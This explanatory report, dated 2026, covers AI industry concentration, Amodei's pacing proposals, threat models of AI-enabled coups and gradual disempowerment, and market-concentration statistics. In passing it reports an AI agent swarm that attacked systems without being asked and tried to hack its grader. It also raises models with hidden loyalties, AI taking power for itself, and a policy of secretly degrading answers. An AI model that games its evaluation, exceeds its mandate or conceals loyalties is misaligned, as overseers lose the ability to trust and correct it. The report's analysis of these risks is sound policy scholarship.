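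Sacks had rejected an earlier appeal from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in September. He told them they were free to slow down on their own, since they were the frontier, but not to ask for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to face product liability instead of a government approval process. Liability costs depend more on the harm a product does than on the size of the company that makes it, which fits his concern for small firms. But liability works mainly after the harm is done, and a small company may be unable to pay for a large accident.

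He also thinks the fears behind such proposals are exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure set off September's push for regulation. The argument about compliance costs does not depend on this claim about motives.

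The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued along these lines for years. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), its co-founder Marc Andreessen borrowed the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers." Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers profited from the ban. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. He wanted large AI companies to be free to build as fast as they could, but he didn't want the government to protect them from competition.

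A safety rule can be worth having even if it benefits a company that supports it. Critics of such rules also have financial interests. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology startups, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many young AI companies that would have to pay to comply with any rules that applied to them. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, so a law that protected the largest developers from competition could help one part of its portfolio and hurt another.

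## The case for a few developers under strict public rules

Some supporters of strict AI safety rules see no reason to want more companies at the frontier. They think a small number of developers is tolerable, and perhaps safer than a large number, as long as governments can inspect them and make them stop. The argument runs roughly as follows, though different people defend different parts of it:

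1. Advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and its developers could lose control of it. Each additional company that can build such a system is another place where this could happen.
2. Competition rewards cutting corners on safety, because a rival can use the time a careful company spends on testing to get ahead.
3. Governments can inspect a few large developers, and slow them down if necessary, more easily than they can dozens.
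4. Governments should therefore put binding rules on the few developers that exist instead of trying to create more.

The link between numbers and danger is partly arithmetic. Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of causing a serious accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent. The probability of at least one accident is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, each developer's risk, is 2 percent (an invented figure), the combined risk is about 6 percent with three developers and 18 percent with ten. Cutting the number of developers from ten to five lowers the combined risk to 9.6 percent, and so does keeping all ten and halving each one's risk. Rules that make developers more careful could therefore reduce the risk as much as having fewer developers.

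Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasizes care in building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

### Why careful companies might still race

The claim that competition rewards cutting corners also has support outside the companies. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, cites research by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others, who describe the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Askell has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so this research is not entirely independent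 of the industry.

Suppose two developers would earn $30 billion each if both took extra time for safety, and $20 billion each if both rushed. If only one rushed, it would earn $40 billion and the other $10 billion. Each developer therefore earns $10 billion more by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush, and each earns $10 billion less than if both had waited. A promise to wait does not change these incentives, but a reliably enforced penalty of more than $10 billion for rushing would.

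In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

Felstead also describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett meant to solve this problem. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it, and other developers would hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the models met defined safety thresholds. In one version, each developer would sign a contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses.

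Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be cleaner, partly because a private agreement to pause could violate antitrust law. His argument is about getting competitors to stop together, and he does not say there should be few of them. He expects antitrust enforcers to keep treating the industry's concentration as a priority.

### Amodei's September call

Amodei made his own case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

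His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

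He proposed three steps, which developers and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for competitors.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support where the law stood in the way.
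- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators matter because a company otherwise controls the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

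Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction, as VandeHei and Allen recount. In July, when employees of several AI companies petitioned for an international framework, Altman had already discussed the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the only joint commitment that followed was a voluntary accord, signed at the White House on September 29, in which the companies promised to police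 themselves. Officials in Washington were in no hurry to go further, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier.

### The November proposals

Amodei's November 30 essay outlined five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes most of the details, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage on waiting periods. The law would work like this:

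- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, because even an unreleased model can go wrong or be stolen. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they licensed, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a model's release, or stop a company from training it at all.
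- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and check that safety practices operated as described.
- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- An agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching safety and security. In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power used for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

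Parekh points out that the power to block training, combined with the capability thresholds, would come close to requiring a license to train. But none of the five principles limits the number of developers. Amodei wants strict rules for whoever reaches the frontier, and such rules could apply to few developers or many.

He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

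Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Other industry leaders made less specific statements around the same time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact on human control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation."

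### Are a few developers easier to govern?

Having few developers helps most when they have to check on each other. If every developer must verify that every other one has stopped, n developers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three developers form 3 pairs and ten form 45. A public agency checking those ten would have only ten companies to inspect. It would still need a team of skilled evaluators for each, so the number of developers would matter, but much less. Strict public rules therefore weaken one of the main reasons for wanting few developers.

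The number of developers in one country can also be misleading, because Chinese companies train advanced models too. A US agency could put evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but not inside DeepSeek or Alibaba. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in multiple countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped, according to Quartz (2026).

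Amodei proposes that the US coordinate with China where possible and keep restricting its access to advanced chips. This may preserve an American lead long enough for a slowdown, but it gives US regulators no control over Chinese developers.

Governments also need the ability to act on what inspectors find. Anthropic has acknowledged, as Felstead notes, that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. An agency that slow could struggle to supervise even three companies.

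Amodei bases the evaluators' role on bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside banks alongside the staff. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, finds the comparison familiar. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. He was criticizing the September plan, under which Anthropic invited evaluators in voluntarily. The November proposals partly answer his objection because they would let the government block a model, but Congress or another legislature would have to enact them first.

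### Would the companies accept binding limits?

Anthropic has long argued that it can improve the industry by example, a strategy Amodei calls the "race to the top." He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he admits the strategy works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

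Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and says Anthropic may lengthen the period.

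Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is scathing about the offer. He supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a system its developer could no longer stop. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. He thinks a company that believes it may be on course for catastrophe should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do.

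Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the company has not slowed down overall. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that it was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

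Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that a company in this position can restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he credits Amodei for admitting that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. On the morning he published his November essay, the stock rose about 8 percent, which suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious threat. They might react differently if an agency blocked a model that a year's revenue depended on.

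A company that refuses to slow down on its own might still accept a law that slows its competitors too. In the example of the two developers, each has good reason to reject a limit that applies only to itself and to welcome one that applies to both. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement is consistent with sincere concern, but also with a promise the company does not expect to have to keep.

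Amodei's defenders can reply that his proposals would bind Anthropic too, perhaps sooner than its competitors. The developer with the most capable model would reach a capability threshold first, and rivals could catch up while it waited, so the plan is an odd choice for a leader that only wants protection from competition. But Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." If all the leading developers slow down equally, they keep their relative positions, and a newcomer still has to meet the same requirements.

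A specific bill reveals a company's intentions better than an essay does. Anthropic promised to revise a draft bill it had circulated in Congress after angry safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Any bill they pass would still go to President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

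## The case that concentrated control is itself a catastrophic risk

Even if a few developers were strictly regulated, they and the governments that supervise them would still control the most capable AI. Some researchers fear that whoever controls it could use it to take power permanently, even if the AI did exactly what its operators wanted. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the harm as the political disempowerment of most people.

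Some executives share part of this worry. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei was uneasy about how the AI industry had concentrated power "overnight" and by accident.

A few companies can be very powerful without causing a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires a prediction of permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The main arguments all start from the idea that powerful people have always been restrained by their need for others' cooperation.

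### Seizing power without helpers

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because military units refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

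1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. Leaders replace many of these people with AI systems.
3. The systems obey whoever controls them, where a person might refuse, resign or call a journalist.
4. A very small group, or even one person, can then attempt a coup that would once have required thousands of willing helpers.

They also worry about who gets to use the strongest systems. A chief executive or senior official could demand exclusive access, citing security or productivity, and would have help with strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking that nobody else could match. A model might also have a hidden loyalty to one person that testing failed to reveal.

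Anthropic has already given a closed network of partners early access to a model that it withheld from the public, through a program called Glasswing. *The coup that arrived early*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as an instance of the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors describe, and notes that such access can arise without bad intentions. But a model shared among several organizations is very different from one that a single person controls.

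A coup of this kind might not benefit even the people who staged it. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader observed that the plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and could not easily also use people to control it. A system with goals its developers did not intend could take power for itself.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which people lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They think that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions cannot run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence restrains governments even more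 than elections do.

A government needs taxes from productive citizens, so it has a reason to educate them. It needs police and soldiers, who may disobey if it mistreats the communities they come from. It also needs judges and officials, who use discretion when they apply the law. Even autocracies have these needs. South Korea and Taiwan invested in public education under authoritarian rule. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an important reason that both later became democracies.

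AI could weaken each of these ties. A government could live on taxes from AI profits, police its citizens with automated surveillance, and use AI to draft laws too complicated for most people to follow. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. People might still live comfortably but have little say over how the economy or the state worked. In a worse scenario, they would have to compete with AI for land and energy, and might not be able to afford necessities.

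Attempts to fix one institution could weaken another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people who had lost their jobs could still buy food, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Their argument is only partly about concentration. Companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, but power might eventually pass to AI systems that no small group of people controls. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the coup report with two others, also takes gradual change seriously. She told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that growing inequality and a weaker public understanding of the world could be as dangerous as a deliberate power grab.

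### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those organizations' hold on power.

Suppose a year of school costs a government $10,000 per pupil and later brings in $15,000 in extra taxes, a gain of $5,000. If AI takes the job the pupil would have had, the extra taxes disappear and the government loses $10,000. Voters may still insist on schools, but the government no longer has a financial reason to pay for them.

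Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from a natural resource such as oil. Many of these countries are poorer and grow more slowly than countries with diverse economies, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI's version to be stronger because AI could also replace workers and will not run out. Oil states still need some workers and will eventually run out of oil, so they have a reason to develop other industries.

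Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource wealth does not determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman partly to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

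Norway did better still, saving its oil income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the resource curse. Their theory is therefore most alarming for autocracies, and how far it applies elsewhere depends on how well democratic institutions hold up. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the essays rejects the standard account of the resource curse.

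Drago and Laine offer a way to check their forecast. The curse would be taking hold if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its government revenue from oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### What has happened so far

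Nobody has used AI to stage a coup, and governments still rely on human taxpayers, soldiers and judges. The clearest signs that an organization could manage with fewer people come from AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

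Chan and colleagues also calculate that if AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Frontier developers now employ thousands. Those employees can protest or quit, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September, but a company that no longer needed them would have less reason to listen.

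Evidence from the wider economy is weaker. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, includes the centralization of power among the risks it covers. One commenter in the study calls the data on AI's effects on productivity and jobs inconclusive, and points instead to the large share of the S&P 500 stock index now made up by ten companies, most of them AI companies. That share is evidence of concentrated wealth, but it does not show that governments have stopped needing their citizens.

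### Would rivals, armies and courts stop it?

If several companies have similar systems, each could help stop another from seizing power. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's models run the army.

Rivals are less useful if one of them suddenly pulls far ahead. Chan and colleagues write that checks on power work only while no one can vastly "out-think and out-execute the others." They examine what would happen if AI took over AI research completely, using a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds research labor, but each further advance also becomes harder to find:

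- If r is below 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades.
- If r equals 1, progress continues at the same pace.
- If r is above 1, progress speeds up.

Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. A company with a three-month lead at that pace would be ahead by the equivalent of 30 months of progress at today's pace.

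This is far from certain. The data are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. Useful technology might also spread to competitors before the leader could exploit it. The paper has more than 20 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Davidson is one of them, so it is not fully independent support for his view.

Competition may do nothing to prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions could lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country could fall behind its rivals for the same reason. Adding more developers could then increase the pressure to remove people from decisions. Someone who fears a coup has good reason to want many competing developers, but rules that all developers must follow may be a better response to gradual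 disempowerment.

Armies and courts are obstacles to concentrated control today because people staff them. A court can order a president or a chief executive to stop, but someone has to enforce the order. The arguments about coups and gradual disempowerment both depend on governments handing much of this work to AI, which they could refuse to do.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues on sociological grounds that forecasts of gradual decline leave out people's choices. The forecasts describe feedback that worsens the danger but little that would slow it, and they show societies sliding toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička cites the military historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Strikes, political movements and new laws could change the outcome.

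Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some resistance. They think companies would use their money to weaken it, and that countries that limited AI might fall behind those that didn't. Still, Jedlička is right that they say much less about how people might fight back. The criticism applies less to a sudden coup, which could be over before the public could organize.

### Wider access and its dangers

Giving more people access to powerful AI, an obvious response to concentrated power, would also make misuse easier. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing capabilities among several parties but warns that distributing them widely has its own risks.

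Drago and Laine want to reduce the danger of misuse first, so that governments have less reason to restrict access to AI. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for crash programs to develop defensive technology, including systems that screen DNA orders, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, and use AI to rewrite insecure software. Drago and Laine would then spread AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them, and use the extra time to strengthen democratic institutions.

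They may have less time than they expected. In 2025 they cited a trend suggesting that AI was almost seven years from handling month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects to a handful of companies deciding who may do frontier research. He accepts that AI could help people make weapons and rejects "openness at all costs." But he cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse if a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski was more troubled that the company thought it had the right to make that decision.

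He wants a research commons, a shared institution where scientists from universities and industry could work at the frontier without joining one of the leading companies. It would need enormous computing power, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and businesses. He bases the idea on the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone. He also thinks the commons would improve safety, because aviation and medicine became safer when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge accepted ideas.

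Konwinski concedes that the commons would never match the budgets of the largest companies, though he hopes having less money would push its researchers toward ideas those companies overlook. The commons could train independent experts and expose flaws in commercial models, but it would offer much less protection against a company or government that had exclusive use of a far stronger system.

Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that partial versions of such plans could backfire. Open models still leave outsiders dependent on whoever owns the hardware, and if a public computing center offers only closed models, its managers become the new gatekeepers. Lovén therefore wants rules that tie open models to public computing, so that it is hard to adopt one without the other. Konwinski's commons would face this problem if its best models came from companies that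 could withdraw them.

### Dividing control

Other proposals would limit what the people in charge can do with AI they already have. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that companies monitor how their staff use AI and restrict access to "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. Companies would also publish detailed specifications of how their models should behave, so that outsiders could look for weaknesses. These measures treat executives as a possible threat. A safety test showing that a model reliably obeys its operators offers little reassurance if those operators might misuse it. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could help, but only if they can also see what senior staff ask the models to do.

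In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a broader plan, something like a constitutional separation of powers for AI. They divide society into people, the state, businesses and AI systems. They count some AI systems as actors because of their influence, without claiming that these systems are conscious or have rights. They then ask which actors hold each of five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people believe), authoritative and physical. A company with a modest share of the AI market could still have great epistemic power through a popular assistant.

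Their safeguards include review boards, public reporting and sunset clauses, which make a rule or power expire unless lawmakers renew it. They assume a liberal democracy with a market economy and leave authoritarian states for separate study.

Governments need limits too. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems working for the government should have to obey the law, that the public should see key information about how those systems are meant to behave, and that citizens' groups should have AI that can detect official abuses. They also warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except one it favored.

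## How concentrated the industry is, and whether newcomers can enter

How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on the layer of the AI stack and the measure used, so both those who want to break up dominant AI companies and those who think the market is still open can cite figures to support their view. A few suppliers dominate the key steps of chipmaking by any measure. The market for AI models looks competitive by the number of models but highly concentrated by how much businesses spend on them.

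### Concentration by layer

Akimitsu calculated an HHI for every layer with enough data. Some sources report small firms only as a combined total. Akimitsu leaves the square of that total out of the sum, in effect assuming that many tiny firms share it, so the published figures are minimums. For example, if three firms have 30 percent each and unnamed firms have the other 10, the result is 3 × 30², or 2,700, but the true score would be 2,800 if a single firm held the rest.

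Dividing 10,000 by an HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score, which is easier to picture. If n firms are equal in size, each has 100/n percent of the market, so their HHI is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
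| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Only models and cloud computing fall below 1,800, the HHI above which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated. Akimitsu gives no HHI for AI accelerators, but Nvidia's 86 percent share alone contributes 86², or 7,396. An HHI that high is equivalent to a market with fewer than 1.4 firms of equal size.

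The figures vary in quality, and Akimitsu labels them accordingly. The cloud figure uses shares of revenue as a stand-in for shares of computing capacity. Cloud companies also earn revenue from ordinary websites and business software, so the figure is only weak evidence of who controls the chips used for AI. Several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates.

A dominant supplier can hurt its customers by raising its price or by cutting them off, and Akimitsu argues that being cut off is the greater danger for the minerals used in chips. If a metal accounts for 0.1 percent of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by about 0.1 percent. But a chipmaker that cannot get the metal may have to stop production. China, which produces nearly all primary gallium, required licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in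 2024.

### Many firms, few countries

Akimitsu also counted frontier models by the organization that released them. The HHI for 2025 was about 490, roughly what it would be if 20 organizations had each released the same number of models. When the models are grouped by the developer's home country, the HHI rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, which is higher than it would be if two countries had each released half the models.

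Concentration is higher when measured by country than by firm partly because combining firms' shares raises the HHI. Ten firms with 10 percent each have an HHI of 1,000. If five of them are American and five are Chinese, the same market has an HHI of 5,000 when measured by country.

The 2026 country figure is also unreliable, because it covers only 23 models released through July. The full-year figure for 2025 is more reliable. Of the 164 models released that year, 48 percent were Chinese and 41 percent were American. Those shares together contribute about 4,040 points, the equivalent of 2.5 countries with equal shares. That is still a clear increase since 2023.

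Counting releases does not measure usage, so a company that publishes ten obscure models counts for ten times as much as one that publishes a single very popular model.

### Following the money

Akimitsu's figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of activity there in July 2026, and models from American AI developers had 33 percent. Akimitsu describes this as a snapshot of one service rather than a full count of model use.

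The snapshot is probably unrepresentative. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, their study of open models, but rejected it because they found its users and selection of models too limited and its figures skewed toward models that are hard to buy elsewhere. A large company that uses Claude or GPT usually buys it from the developer or a cloud company, so that spending doesn't appear in OpenRouter's rankings.

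Spending gives a very different picture. In its annual survey of business customers, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on access to models through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets a company's software send requests to a model. OpenAI receives 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Their combined HHI is:

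55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

A year earlier, the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent, which give a concentration index of 2,770. In one year, the market went from the equivalent of 3.6 equal-sized firms to about 2.5. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing Anthropic ahead. Anthropic also ranks first among business customers in other data, but by a smaller margin.

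The market for open-weight models is no less concentrated. A Chinese news report on the same survey, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), puts Moonshot's Kimi at 61 percent of US business spending on open models, DeepSeek at 15, Zhipu's GLM at 11, Meta's Llama at 7 and Alibaba's Qwen at 3. Those shares give an HHI of 4,125. The newsletter Interconnects has also described adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated," despite their large number.

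ChatGPT is even further ahead among consumers, with more than 81 percent of website and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That share alone adds about 6,560 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration.

| What the analyst counts | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
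|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Business spending on API access, 2025 | at least 2,770 | 3.6 |
| Business spending on API access, 2026 | at least 4,067 | 2.5 |
| US business spending on open models, 2026 | at least 4,125 | 2.4 |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | at least 6,560 | 1.5 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the stack. This is true if API access to models is measured by use on OpenRouter, but not if it is measured by revenue, as Akimitsu measures the cloud market. By revenue, API access is almost as concentrated as high-bandwidth memory and far more concentrated than cloud computing. Packaging and lithography are the most concentrated layers whichever measure is used.

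The consumer figure is the least certain. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT. With 49 percent of the market, ChatGPT would contribute about 2,400 points instead of 6,560. Differences in method could explain much of the gap. For example, counting sessions rather than users gives extra weight to people who open a chatbot many times a day.

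The boundary of the consumer market is also hard to define. Someone with a factual question can ask ChatGPT or type it into Google, which may answer with AI. Graphite, the company that estimated ChatGPT's share of sessions, used to compare AI with search engines but found it could no longer do so reliably (Southern, 2026, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*).

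### What downloads add

Longpre and colleagues analyzed the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Their data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day. Most of their analysis excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software often fetches old models that nobody is really using.

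Researchers found that the concentration of model downloads fell for several years, then began to rise again in 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Their share collapsed after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted. The rise in 2025 came as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together attracted 14 percent of recent downloads.

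Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8 percent. More than half of the downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals or international online groups.

Longpre and colleagues consider downloads by far the most reliable measure of how widely people use open models, though four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face. Download counts don't show how much each copy is used. A student who tries a model once counts as much as a company that downloads it once and runs it a million times a day.

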